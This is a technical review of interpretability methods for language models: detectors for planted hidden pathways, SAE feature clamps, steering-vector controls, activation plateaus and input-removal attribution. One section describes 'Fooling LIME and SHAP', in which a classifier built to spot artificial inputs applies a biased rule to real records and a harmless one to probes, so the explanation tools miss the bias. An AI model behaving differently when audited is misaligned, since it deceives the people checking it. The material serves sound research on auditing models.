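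HPC checks each neuron separately, so it cannot detect an abnormal combination of ordinary values. Another version first projects each later layer's activity onto a flat approximation to its 30 nearest normal examples. This raised the score on in-range pathways to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on Qwen's agreement task. It did not help enough on the gender task in GPT-2 (0.57) or Qwen (0.48), so an edit with a low score could still work through an abnormal combination.

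Averaging also obscures some instability in HPC's scores. When Liu and Chen pooled the edits from all GPT-2 gender configurations instead of averaging the configurations' scores, HPC's AUROC on the silent, hijack and distributed pathways was only 0.68 to 0.77. When they reran one GPT-2 configuration on a different GPU, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853, and HPC's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.76. HPC still outperformed site distance in both comparisons, but a score from a single configuration is not very reliable.

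### Searching for a successful edit

Searching for an edit that works may turn up edits that work through hidden pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted silent, hijack or distributed pathways, between 81 and 100 per cent of its successes on the gender task got most of their effect from the planted units. DAS is trained to produce the intended answer, and the planted pathway was evidently easier to use than the model's own.

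DAS still succeeded on 8 to 26 per cent of gender examples with these pathways when it could not use the genuine direction or the 32 directions along which activations varied most. At least 76 per cent of those successes depended mainly on the planted units.

The result for DAS directions learned on unmodified models is more relevant to negative clamps. Training could not have steered these directions towards the planted pathways, because those had not been added yet. But when Liu and Chen applied the directions to the modified models at 0.2 to 4 times the usual strength, the same three families supplied most of the effect in 31 to 77 per cent of gender successes. On agreement, where the models' own signal is stronger, the share was 2 to 24 per cent. So a direction that is reasonable at normal strength can become misleading when pushed too far, at least in a model whose hidden pathways start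 just outside the normal range.

In GPT-2, a penalty on abnormal activity in later layers helped when DAS was trained on the gender task with these pathways present. It cut the share of successes that depended mainly on planted units from at least 98.5 per cent to under 5 per cent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent. The penalty did not solve the problem when DAS had to avoid the genuine direction, as at least 92 per cent of the remaining successes still depended mainly on the planted units.

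### Unmodified models

The benchmark shows what a detector can find when a hidden pathway exists, but not how often real models contain one. Liu and Chen therefore applied HPC to unmodified models and counted the successful edits that scored above 1, which means that abnormal neuron values supplied more than a typical preference. For whole-activation patches, mean-difference edits and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8 per cent of successful edits scored above 1 in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none did in Qwen2.5-7B.

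Even when DAS could not use the genuine direction, it usually gave the same result. In Pythia-6.9B, with only one further direction excluded, it succeeded on 24 to 33 per cent of examples, and none of its 2,232 successes scored above 1. The model may carry the genuine signal along more directions than the experimenters excluded.

In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes on agreement (32 per cent) and 10 of 71 on gender scored above 1 with one further direction excluded, and the shares were similar with four excluded. All of these edits were at the last token, and they drove normally active neurons outside their ranges instead of switching on inactive ones. Liu and Chen call them candidates because they have no true label to check against. Later layers may also react to the correction itself, which would make the measured loss too large.

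On models with planted pathways, a score above 1 caught 80 to 94 per cent of wrong-mechanism successes from the silent, hijack and distributed families, but at most 2.6 per cent of those from in-range pathways. If 30 per cent of all successes in an unmodified model relied on abnormal combinations, and this check caught 2.6 per cent of them, it would flag only about 0.8 per cent of all successes. The low percentages elsewhere are therefore good evidence that standard edits on these tasks seldom depend on single neurons leaving their ranges, but very little evidence about whether they depend on abnormal combinations.

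It also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, and only every second layer in the two largest models. It could therefore miss a hidden pathway that runs through attention or through neurons at another position.

### Applying the test to a negative clamp

Liu and Chen did not test SAE clamps, but negative edits to SAE features have produced abnormal activations in image models. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) examined four set-ups that remove concepts by multiplying features by negative numbers. With a typical multiplier, between 18.8 and 83.7 per cent of activation values fell outside their original distribution. The paper presents this as a sign that the method does not remove concepts in a targeted way. But the planted-pathway results show that an abnormal activation does not establish how an edit works, so the later layers need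 a separate test.

A good first test would use Farrell and colleagues' question about antibiotic resistance, where clamping feature 9163 to −20 changed the answer from A to C. One could repeat the clamp while holding the later neurons within their normal ranges. If the answer returned to A, the wrong answer depended on abnormal activity and the model still had what it needed to answer correctly. If the answer stayed at C, individual neurons leaving their normal ranges would not explain the change, though an abnormal combination of activations still might. Repeating the test at −5, −10 and −15 would show whether abnormal activity begins at about the point where the answer starts to change.

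The method would need several changes:

- Their clamp acts on every token where the feature is active, so the test would have to hold neurons at all of those positions and later ones, not only at the last token.
- The questions have four options instead of two. The preference could be the score of the chosen option minus that of the correct one.
- The clamp's push also travels along the residual stream and can affect the output without passing through any MLP neuron. Holding the neurons would not remove that part of the effect.

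Choosing the normal prompts is harder. The 172 questions that gemma-2b-it answers correctly in every order provide 1,032 prompts on which it chooses C, since C is correct in six of the 24 orders. With that many values, one or two prompts determine each end of a range that runs from the 0.1st to the 99.9th percentile. The model also answers all of these prompts correctly. If the claim is that the clamp makes the model ignorant, questions it gets wrong without any edit would be a better reference. Gemma-2b-it gets 713 of the 1,273 biology questions wrong, which is enough to try this.

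An experimenter could then check the adapted test by planting a pathway for it to detect. They could add a unit to a later layer that switches on only when the projection onto the feature's decoder direction is more negative than on any ordinary prompt, and make it push the model towards a wrong answer. If the test missed this unit at −20, it would provide little reassurance about any pathways the model already has.

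### Parasite features

Even a perfect detector of abnormal activity would miss some parasite features, which is Sutter and colleagues' term for misleading patches that link two directions the model itself does not connect. Their starting example is a model with an extra neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Yet a patch along a line halfway between the neuron's direction and the one that controls verb number will make gender appear to control the verb.

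Their main theorem explains how this works in general. Swapping one learned coordinate between two runs changes the activation to

$$h' = h_t + \bigl(r \cdot (h_s - h_t)\bigr)\,q,$$

where $h_t$ is the activation being edited and $h_s$ the one that supplies the new value. The edit measures the difference between them along $r$ and then moves the activation along $q$. In standard DAS, $q$ and $r$ are the same direction. A more flexible linear map lets them differ, as long as $r \cdot q = 1$.

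Suppose masculine subjects lie near −1 on $r$ and feminine ones near +1. A perpendicular direction $s$ controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Singular subjects lie at −3 on $s$ and plural ones at +3, and the model chooses a plural verb when the value is above 1. Let $q = r + 3s$, and patch along $q$ from "woman" into "man". The two differ by 2 along $r$, so the patch moves the activation by 6 along $s$, from −3 to +3, and the verb becomes plural. Patching between two masculine nouns that differ by 0.2 along $r$ moves the activation by 0.6 along $s$, and the verb stays singular. The patch therefore passes the swap test for a rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs, even though English has no such rule.

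The edited activation in this example has the same two coordinates as an activation for "women", so there may be nothing abnormal for site distance or HPC to detect.

Sutter and colleagues deleted the two dimensions that their addition patch used. They also trained similar patches to make the same carry signal change the answer by each number from 1 to 9, instead of by 10. Each of these patches worked at least 96.6 per cent of the time. A carry should not change a sum by 7, so the success of the original patch is weak evidence that the model uses that signal to carry.

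They also moved activations to many points in the plane of the two learned dimensions and recorded the output at each. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. For the false gender rule, masculine and feminine prompts both lay in a region where the output did not change, and the direction that separated them was perpendicular to the one that changed the verb. A researcher can use such a map to find a parasite feature even when the edited activation is normal.

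Sutter and colleagues speculate that an SAE could merge two such directions into one feature. A clamp on an SAE feature has a similar structure, because the encoder determines where the feature is active and the decoder determines the direction of the push. This structure would fit Farrell and colleagues' result in gemma-2b-it, where random directions worked as well as the biology ones. Zero-ablating feature 9163, the closest equivalent to deleting the two dimensions in the addition experiment, did not change the answer.

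## Separating a feature's effect from the size of the edit

Zero ablation and a clamp to −20 differ only in how far they move an activation along a feature's direction. The larger edit may work because of that direction or only because of its size, and Farrell and colleagues' random-direction controls gave conflicting results. An experimenter can test these explanations by changing the edit's size or direction, or by undoing the edit partway through the model.

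### Edits of natural size

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) applies all three approaches to function vectors. Researchers make a function vector, a type of steering vector, by averaging the outputs of a few attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. For translation into Spanish, each prompt gives ten example pairs, such as "dog" and "perro", followed by a new word. A shuffled version contains the same words but pairs them wrongly, so it no longer demonstrates translation. Adding the function vector at the last token of the shuffled prompt should make the model translate anyway.

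The vector might work by putting the model into the state the correct prompt would have produced. In that case, transplanting the correct prompt's activation should also work, and so should a function vector scaled down to the length of the natural difference between the two prompts' activations. Shih and colleagues tested both predictions on 64 new prompts per model, using translation in Llama-3.1-8B and conversion from present to past tense in Qwen2.5-7B.

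Each edit's score is how much it favoured the right answer over a wrong one, in log-probability, divided by the gain from replacing the last token's activations at the chosen layer and every later one with those from the correct prompt. A score of 1 means the edit helped about as much as the correct prompt itself would.

| Edit to the last token | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
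| Function vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Correct prompt's activation, at one layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Natural change for that prompt, at the function vector's length | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural change from other prompts, same length | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Function vector for a different task, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

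At full strength, the function vector was 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to the size of a natural change, it had almost no effect, and neither did the transplanted activation. Steering therefore did not work by restoring the model's normal activation at that layer and token.

The scores at the two lengths are consistent with an effect that grows in proportion to the vector's length. If it did, an edit 77 times shorter would score $0.544/77 \approx 0.007$ in Qwen, which is the measured value. The same calculation gives 0.032 for Llama, inside the 95 per cent confidence interval of −0.002 to 0.035. Two lengths are too few to establish that the relationship is linear, but they give no sign of a threshold above which the long vector triggers something the short one does not.

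The natural change may also be small because the model had not yet formed a representation of the task at that token. Shih and colleagues added the vectors at blocks 7 and 8, but the heads that supplied them appear to be in layers 16 to 18 in Qwen and layer 13 in Llama. The edit may therefore add something earlier than the model normally does, and at a much larger magnitude. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the transplant can't rule out a task state at another token or layer.

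For an SAE clamp, an experimenter could reword the text so that the feature switches off, and measure how far the activation moves. That distance reflects every difference between the two wordings, so it could easily exceed 30.88, the distance that a clamp to −20 moves feature 9163 from its maximum. The rewording would move the activation much less along the feature's own direction. A clamp can therefore move the activation no farther overall than a rewording does, but push it far beyond its natural range along one direction, so it makes sense to report how the two compare both in total distance and along the feature's direction.

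### Other directions of the same length

An equal-norm control keeps the length of the edit and changes its direction. If the effect disappears, length alone cannot explain the original result. In Llama, no comparison direction scored above 0.085. In Qwen, the vector for a different task scored at least as high as the vector for the correct task, and so did both directions based on natural changes. Only the random direction scored much lower. An experimenter who tested only random directions would have concluded that the Qwen vector was specific to its task.

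This difference between the two models may not be general. Shih and colleagues studied one task and one layer per model, and chose both because steering worked well there. The Qwen vector was also much longer relative to natural changes.

Random directions are a weak comparison because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, they are nearly perpendicular to any direction of interest. Edits of equal length can also disturb the model by very different amounts. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore matched edits by how much they changed the model's output probabilities on unrelated prompts. For a small edit $cv$, this change, measured as a KL divergence, is approximately

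$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\,v^{\top} F v,$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the output is to movement in each direction. They adjusted $c$ until every direction had a $\kappa$ of about 0.1.

In Qwen3-14B, a vector against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) raised the relevant score by 4.23. None of 320 random directions did as well, but the strongest 5 per cent raised it by at least 2.35, more than half as much. Luo and colleagues also built 320 directions from the same pairs of examples as the real vector, choosing the sign of each pair's difference at random. Four of these raised the score more than the real vector did, but all four were very similar to it (cosine above 0.8), so their success is poor evidence that an unrelated direction would work.

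Steering often passes controls like these. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested 109 steering settings in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average. Three kinds of control had average effects near zero: random directions of the same length, directions with shuffled signs, and random directions matched on their effect on unrelated prompts. However, the spread of the effects matters as well as the average, because random directions push some answers up and others down, and so would average near zero even if individual directions had large effects.

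A random edit can also have an effect. One random direction in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) lowered the measured outcome by 6.58 and 7.81 percentage points at two strengths, and *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that some larger Qwen models drift towards English under random edits. The steering effect should therefore be compared with the effect of a random edit as well as with an unedited run.

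When steering vectors differ in length, it is easy to mistake an effect of length for one of direction. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) concludes that coherence depends on direction as well as size. Part of its evidence is that, at a multiplier of 3, a vector for autonomy still worked while one for deference made the output collapse. But the deference vector was 2.7 times as long before scaling, so length alone might explain the difference.

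Even an effect that is specific to one direction may not come from the intended concept. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from multiple-choice questions in which A, B and C stood for taboo, normal and expected behaviour. They then changed which letter stood for which behaviour and kept the vectors fixed. Under all five new assignments, the vectors favoured the original letters more than the original meanings. After subtracting the effects of random vectors of the same length, the effect on the letters ranged from 3.00 to 4.13 and the effect on the meanings from −0.97 to 2.18.

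The meanings mattered more on another dataset, which covered moral judgements of actions. Shih and colleagues found that the effects of function vectors also did not adjust when the answer labels changed. Clamps tested only on multiple-choice questions could have the same problem, and an equal-norm control would not reveal it.

### Undoing the edit at a later layer

An edit might cause the next few layers to compute something new, which the model then uses, or its effect might depend on the added vector staying in the residual stream. To distinguish these, an experimenter can add $v$ at one layer and subtract it at a later one. Just before the subtraction, the residual stream is

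$$h + v + w,$$

where $h$ is its value in an unedited run and $w$ is everything that the layers in between did differently because of the edit. The subtraction leaves $h + w$. If the effect survives, $w$ is enough to produce it, which rules out the explanation that later layers must read the added vector directly.

Shih and colleagues tried this with 14 function vectors from four tasks. In every case, early subtraction removed the task-specific effect. Much of the effect survived only when they delayed subtraction until blocks 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama. Comparison directions began to affect the answer earlier, at blocks 9 to 15 in Qwen and 8 to 10 in Llama. Shih and colleagues therefore found no evidence that the model quickly turns the vector into a separate, lasting representation of the task.

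The subtraction can be a large edit too. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) tracked injected vectors through later layers and found that they shrank as the residual stream returned towards its unedited direction. If the layers in between had already cancelled a fifth of $v$, subtracting all of $v$ would leave $0.2v$ in the opposite direction. If $v$ were 77 times the natural size, that remainder would be about 15 times that size. Measuring how much of $v$ is left and subtracting only that amount would avoid this.

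### An edited value that the model uses

Shih and colleagues also made an edit that did change the information the model used in its computation. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to track a state through a series of moves and write down the state after each one. In one of the two sets of rules they used, equivalent to turning and flipping a square, the order of the moves matters. Part of the state depends only on which moves occurred, and the rest is a hidden bit that depends on their order.

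At the token where the model had written the current hidden bit, the edit used only 16 directions to shift the activation towards its average for the opposite bit. The written text stayed the same. If the model uses the edited bit, it should apply the next move to that bit rather than the written one. It did so in 91 per cent of cases with the square's rules and 80 per cent with the others. In a Mistral model, the figures were 94 and 93 per cent.

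Edits confined to 16 random directions worked only about 2 per cent of the time. But projecting a vector onto 16 random directions out of 3,584 keeps only about 7 per cent of its length. Unless Shih and colleagues rescaled these edits, they were much shorter than the real one and were not an equal-norm control. Two other controls provide better evidence:

- **Move-swap:** They kept the edited bit and changed the next move. The model's answer followed the move it was given more often than the alternative, by 68 percentage points with the square's rules and 57 with the others. A push towards one fixed answer would not change with the move.
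- **Conflicting continuation:** They took the activation from another text that had the opposite bit at this point but a different next bit from the one the current move required. The model followed the current move in 90 and 80 per cent of cases. This makes it unlikely that the transplanted activation simply carried over a ready-made answer.

Under the second set of rules, a function vector for the same puzzle produced the intended next state in 64 per cent of held-out cases, not far below the bit edit's 80 per cent. But the median cosine similarity between the two edits was only 0.254, and at most 13.4 per cent of the function vector's squared length lay in the 16 directions.

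Most SAE features have no exact rule for what should happen next, so a move-swap test of a clamp would be less precise. One could keep the text that activates the feature and change the question about it. If the clamp removes the concept of natural selection, it should do the most damage on questions whose answers depend on natural selection. If it only pushes the model towards answer C, the model should favour C whatever the question.

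### Why response curves have thresholds

A response curve shows the effect of an edit at many strengths. If the effect begins while the feature coefficient is still in its normal range, it does not require an abnormal coefficient. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports such a curve for one feature in a Gemma model. Without steering, 5.6 per cent of replies to questions about the model itself used "we". The share rose to 86.1 per cent at a strength of −100 and 100 per cent at −200, where the text was still coherent, but fell to zero at +100 and +200. The edits at −200 and +200 are the same size, so size alone cannot explain the difference. At −400 and +400 the text became repetitive, which looks more like an effect of size.

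Many response curves are flat until some strength and then change quickly. This can happen even if every unit of the edit has the same effect inside the model, because of how models turn scores into probabilities. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse a simplified model in which the scores change in a straight line with the steering strength $\alpha$. With two possible answers, the probability of the first is then

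$$p(\alpha) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(m + s\alpha)}},$$

where $m$ is its starting log-odds and $s$ is the change per unit of steering. Suppose the log-odds of answer A over answer C are 15 when a feature is clamped to zero, and fall by 1 for each unit below that.

| Clamp value | Log-odds of A over C | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | above 0.9999 |
| −5 | 10 | above 0.9999 |
| −10 | 5 | 0.993 |
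| −15 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −20 | −5 | 0.007 |

This closely resembles Farrell and colleagues' curve for feature 9163. If the same line continued above zero, lowering the coefficient from 10.88 to 0 would reduce the log-odds by nearly 11 with no visible change in the probability. So zero ablation may have an effect even when the probability doesn't visibly change, and plotting the log-odds would show it.

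Real curves sometimes fit the formula very well. In *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), which measured the probability with a probe on the final layer, logistic curves explained a median of 99.999 per cent of the variation across 468 fits. But not every response has a threshold. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found nearly straight response curves in Llama-3.1-8B. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that when there are many possible tokens, most tokens' probabilities rise, peak and fall as the strength increases, while a few tokens end up with most of the probability. An answer can therefore lose probability only because another token's score is rising faster.

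### Activation plateaus

A threshold can also arise because small changes to an activation barely affect the model's output. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated early activations in GPT-2 small towards random directions while keeping their length fixed. The output barely changed until activations from real text had been rotated by about 40 degrees, which moves an activation by about two-thirds of its length. They found no such plateau around artificial random activations.

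In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved an activation step by step from its value on one prompt to its value on another. With dissimilar prompts, the output stayed nearly constant, changed sharply, and then stayed nearly constant again. The output changed more steadily when the prompts were similar. They describe the ranges where the output stayed nearly constant as stable regions. These regions had sharper boundaries in larger and more fully trained models and did not appear in untrained ones.

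In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the effect through GPT-2 Large. The plateaus became flatter and their boundaries sharper with each layer. Holding the MLP outputs constant removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant changed little. The MLPs were also most sensitive to their inputs near the boundaries. A push that has little effect at one layer can thus become a large difference after many layers.

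These results may not apply equally to all models. Janiak and colleagues named Gemma as an exception, and Farrell and colleagues' clamps were on small Gemma models. But Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, relied on plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and five other models. They compared the push needed to leave a plateau along one direction with the push needed along an equal mixture of two. If both directions have the same threshold, the mixture must go

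$$2^{\,1/2 - 1/p}$$

times as far, where $p$ is an exponent that they fitted to the measurements. For SAE decoder directions in Gemma, $p$ averaged 2.28, so a mixture had to go about 4 per cent further. For random directions it averaged 2.03, which makes almost no difference. They interpret this as evidence that models treat feature directions specially, but they also consider the possibility that later layers move any small off-distribution change back towards normal activations.

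### Telling a decision boundary from the end of a plateau

A clamp could therefore change the answer at −15 either because the steadily converging scores of A and C crossed, or because the activation left the region in which later layers absorb changes. The best control for telling these apart is to plot a response curve for each of several equal-norm directions, measuring how far a late layer's activation moves as well as the answer.

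If the clamp only crosses a decision boundary, late-layer activations should change steadily as the edit along the feature's direction grows, with no jump at −15, and edits in most other directions should not change the answer. If the clamp leaves a plateau, late-layer activations should barely change at first and then jump, and edits of similar length in other directions should produce similar jumps. Those jumps need not change the answer to C, or change it at all, so the answer alone is not enough to tell the two cases apart. Janiak and colleagues found that stable regions tend to correspond to different predictions, so the clamp can also leave a plateau and cross a decision boundary at the same time.

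The comparison set should include other SAE decoder directions as well as random ones, since features may leave a plateau sooner than random directions do. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) plots the range of the random curves as a band behind the steering curve, which is a convenient way to present the results. In its Gemma model, the steering curve had left the band by a coefficient of 1,000.

Another check is to add small random changes to the clamped activation. If the output hardly changes, the clamp may have moved the activation into another stable region. If the output is more sensitive than it is around ordinary activations, the clamp has probably moved the activation outside the stable regions. Edits to SAE features could plausibly have this second effect, because *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that activations assembled from SAE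 features lacked the stable regions that surround real ones.

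## What feature attribution found about removing inputs

Researchers ran into the problem of unnatural edits well before they began clamping SAE features. Feature attribution methods score how much each of a model's inputs contributes to its output, and many do this by removing inputs. For example, to see how much age matters to a model that predicts income, a researcher can remove a person's age and measure how the prediction changes. The model still needs a value in that position, so the researcher has to supply a substitute, which may not fit the rest of the record. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives the example of a census record that combines the marital status "never married" with the relationship "husband".

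In this literature, a "feature" is an input variable such as age, not an SAE feature, so "input" is clearer.

### Baseline, marginal and conditional removal

Let $x$ be the case to explain, $S$ the set of inputs to keep and $\bar S$ the set to remove. Each method defines a value $v(S)$, which stands for the model's output when it has only the inputs in $S$. Baseline removal fills the gap with fixed values $x'$, such as zeros or averages:

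$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, x'_{\bar S}).$$

Marginal removal draws the missing values from their overall distribution, ignoring the inputs that remain, and averages the outputs:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,\, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

Conditional removal draws them only from cases that share the remaining values:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,\, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

If we remove the occupation from a 12-year-old's record, marginal removal will sometimes fill in "retired", while conditional removal uses only occupations that 12-year-olds have. Zero ablation and negative clamps both apply baseline removal inside the network, but with different baselines.

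The effect of removing one input usually depends on which others are already missing. Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle this by adding the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change that each one makes:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before input $i$. Frye, Rowat and Feige list four axioms that only this formula satisfies. The credits add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. If two value functions are combined in a weighted sum, their credits combine in the same way. An input that never changes $v$ gets no credit, and two inputs that always change $v$ equally get equal credit. All four axioms concern $v$, so they don't determine which kind of removal should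 define $v$.

### Two inputs that are always equal

Suppose a model has two binary inputs that are always equal. Both are 1 half the time and 0 the other half. The model is

$$f = x_1 + k(x_1 - x_2).$$

The second term is zero on all real data, so the output equals $x_1$ for any $k$. The value of $k$ affects the output only on impossible inputs, where $f(1,0) = 1 + k$ and $f(0,1) = -k$.

To explain the output at $(1,1)$ by marginal removal, we need $v$ for four sets. With no inputs it is the average output, 0.5, and with both it is 1. Keeping only $x_1$ averages $f(1,0)$ and $f(1,1)$, and keeping only $x_2$ averages $f(0,1)$ and $f(1,1)$:

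$$v(\{1\}) = 1 + \tfrac{k}{2}, \qquad v(\{2\}) = \tfrac12 - \tfrac{k}{2}.$$

The input $x_1$ comes first in one order and second in the other, so its credit is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\Big[\big(1 + \tfrac{k}{2}\big) - \tfrac12\Big] + \tfrac12\Big[1 - \big(\tfrac12 - \tfrac{k}{2}\big)\Big] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{k}{2}.$$

The same steps give $\phi_2 = -k/2$. Under conditional removal, if either input is 1, the other is too, so $v(\{1\}) = v(\{2\}) = 1$. Whichever input is added first gets the whole rise from 0.5 to 1, so averaging over the two orders gives each input 0.25. The table gives the credits for $x_1$ and $x_2$, in that order.

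| Removal | Any $k$ | $k = -1$ | $k = 0$ | $k = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of (0, 0) | $1 + k$, $-k$ | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 5, −4 |
| Marginal | $0.5 + k/2$, $-k/2$ | 0, 0.5 | 0.5, 0 | 2.5, −2 |
| Conditional | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

At $k = 4$, marginal removal splits a rise of 0.5 into credits of 2.5 and −2. These credits are so large only because of the outputs 5 and −4, which no real input produces. Conditional removal doesn't use those outputs, but it gives $x_2$ a credit of 0.25 even at $k = 0$, when the model doesn't use $x_2$.

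When $k = -1$, the formula simplifies to $f = x_2$, so marginal removal gives $x_1$ no credit. Yet on real data this model gives the same outputs as the one that uses only $x_1$. If $x_1$ were a person's sex and $x_2$ a perfect stand-in for it, a marginal explanation would show no dependence on sex.

Every value of $k$ fits the training data equally well, so accuracy alone can't determine it, but other details of training might. For instance, a small penalty on large weights would favour $k = -0.5$, which averages the two inputs. Marginal removal would then also give each input 0.25.

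### What trained models do with unnatural inputs

Inputs in real datasets are seldom exactly equal, but strong correlation is enough to cause problems. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) studies permutation importance, a form of marginal removal that shuffles one input's values across the dataset and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. In the paper's example, a model uses both sex and pregnancy as inputs, and shuffling one of them makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men.

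They simulated data from a known rule with ten inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1:

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0\,x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10} + \text{noise}.$$

With 2,000 observations and independent inputs, random forests, small neural networks and linear models all ranked the inputs correctly. Hooker and Mentch then gave $x_1$ and $x_2$ a correlation of 0.9 without changing the rule. The forests and neural networks ranked these two above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, although all five have the same coefficient, and often above $x_9$, which has a larger one. The linear models still ranked the inputs correctly, so correlation alone did not cause the error.

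The forests went wrong because they had to extrapolate. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which divides the input space into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training points in a box. In a simpler simulation where only $x_1$ affects the outcome, the data lay along the diagonal, with no points where $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ low. A box covering this empty corner must also contain training points from elsewhere. In some trees these were points where both inputs are high, and in others points where both are low. Lowering $x_2$ could therefore lower the forest's prediction, even though $x_2$ doesn't affect the outcome. Neural networks failed differently, in that the predictions of a hundred networks agreed closely near the data but diverged away from it.

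Linear models avoid this only when the data determine their coefficients. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.9, they still differ in enough cases to determine the coefficients. In the two-input example they never differ, so a linear model can have any $k$.

Hooker and Mentch tested four alternatives to shuffling an input without retraining the model. They drew new values conditional on the other inputs, dropped the input and retrained, shuffled it and retrained, or drew conditional values and retrained. All four gave about the same ranking. In hourly bicycle rental data, temperature looked important to a random forest when it was shuffled without retraining, but unimportant after retraining.

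However, retraining measures whether some model could do without the input, so we may learn little about the original model. In the two-input example, dropping either input and retraining doesn't hurt performance, so both score zero, although dropping both would remove all the information. Hooker and Mentch found a milder version of this problem. All four alternatives lowered the scores of correlated inputs, so they recommend also removing such inputs in pairs.

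A later version of *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) separates two uses of importance scores. One is to learn about the relationship that produced the data, and extrapolation biases the answer. The other is a "model audit", which takes the trained model as fixed and describes its behaviour. In an audit, the forest's odd prediction in the empty corner is a fact about the forest. Steering experiments are usually audits, so the bias argument does not apply to them directly. But as with the forest, no training data shaped the model's behaviour at the off-distribution points.

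### Models built to hide what they use

Someone can also exploit that freedom deliberately. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, attacked two popular attribution tools. LIME adds noise to an input and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions, while SHAP estimates Shapley values, replacing the inputs it removes with values from a background dataset. Both query the model mainly on artificial inputs. Slack and colleagues therefore trained a random forest to tell real records from artificial ones, and built a classifier that applies a biased rule to the real records and a harmless rule to the artificial ones.

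The experiments used records of 6,172 criminal defendants (the COMPAS dataset), 1,994 communities and 1,000 loan applicants. The biased rule depended only on race in the first two datasets and only on gender in the third. The harmless rule used one or two unrelated inputs.

When the harmless rule used one unrelated input, LIME ranked that input first for every test case in the defendant and community data and for 91 per cent of the loan applicants. These explanations were wrong, because the disguised classifiers matched the biased rule on every real test case. SHAP was harder to fool. With one unrelated input, the attack removed the sensitive input from first place in 84 per cent of defendant cases, 100 per cent of community cases and 85 per cent of loan cases. With two, the figures fell to 67 per cent for defendants and 71 per cent for communities.

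The SHAP figures also overstate the deception. On the community data, where the attack always succeeded, the disguised classifier agreed with the biased rule on only 75 per cent of test cases. It had evidently misclassified some real records as artificial, so its behaviour on real data was also less biased. Agreement was 91 per cent for defendants and 80 per cent for loan applicants.

An attack like this shows what is possible, but Hooker and Mentch's simulations are better evidence about ordinary training. Still, the two-part classifier is a clear example of a model whose behaviour when inputs are removed is unrelated to its behaviour in use. *SHLIME* (2025), which aims to foil such attacks, uses Slack and colleagues' results on the defendant data for comparison.

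### The argument for conditional removal

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, generalise the point about $k$. If the real data always satisfy some equation $\Psi(x) = 0$, adding a multiple of $\Psi$ to a model doesn't change its behaviour on real data. In the two-input example, $\Psi$ is $x_1 - x_2$. Conditional removal gives the same explanation for all models that differ only in this way, while marginal removal can give them different ones.

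They demonstrated this with a neural network that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. They trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when only the sex entry changed. The new network agreed with the old one on 98.5 per cent of the data and was just as accurate. Its marginal Shapley value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional values remained similar. The network had presumably learned to get the same information from other inputs, as the two-input model does at $k = -1$.

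Their second experiment tested explanations against a known right answer. They generated 10,000 records with 20 inputs, each a noisy reading of the same hidden 0 or 1. In 1 per cent of records, the first five inputs read the opposite value. A detector identified these outliers perfectly, and a correct explanation should give the five reversed inputs the most credit. Marginal explanations failed to do so about a quarter of the time with very little noise and two-thirds of the time with the most noise. Conditional explanations failed far less often.

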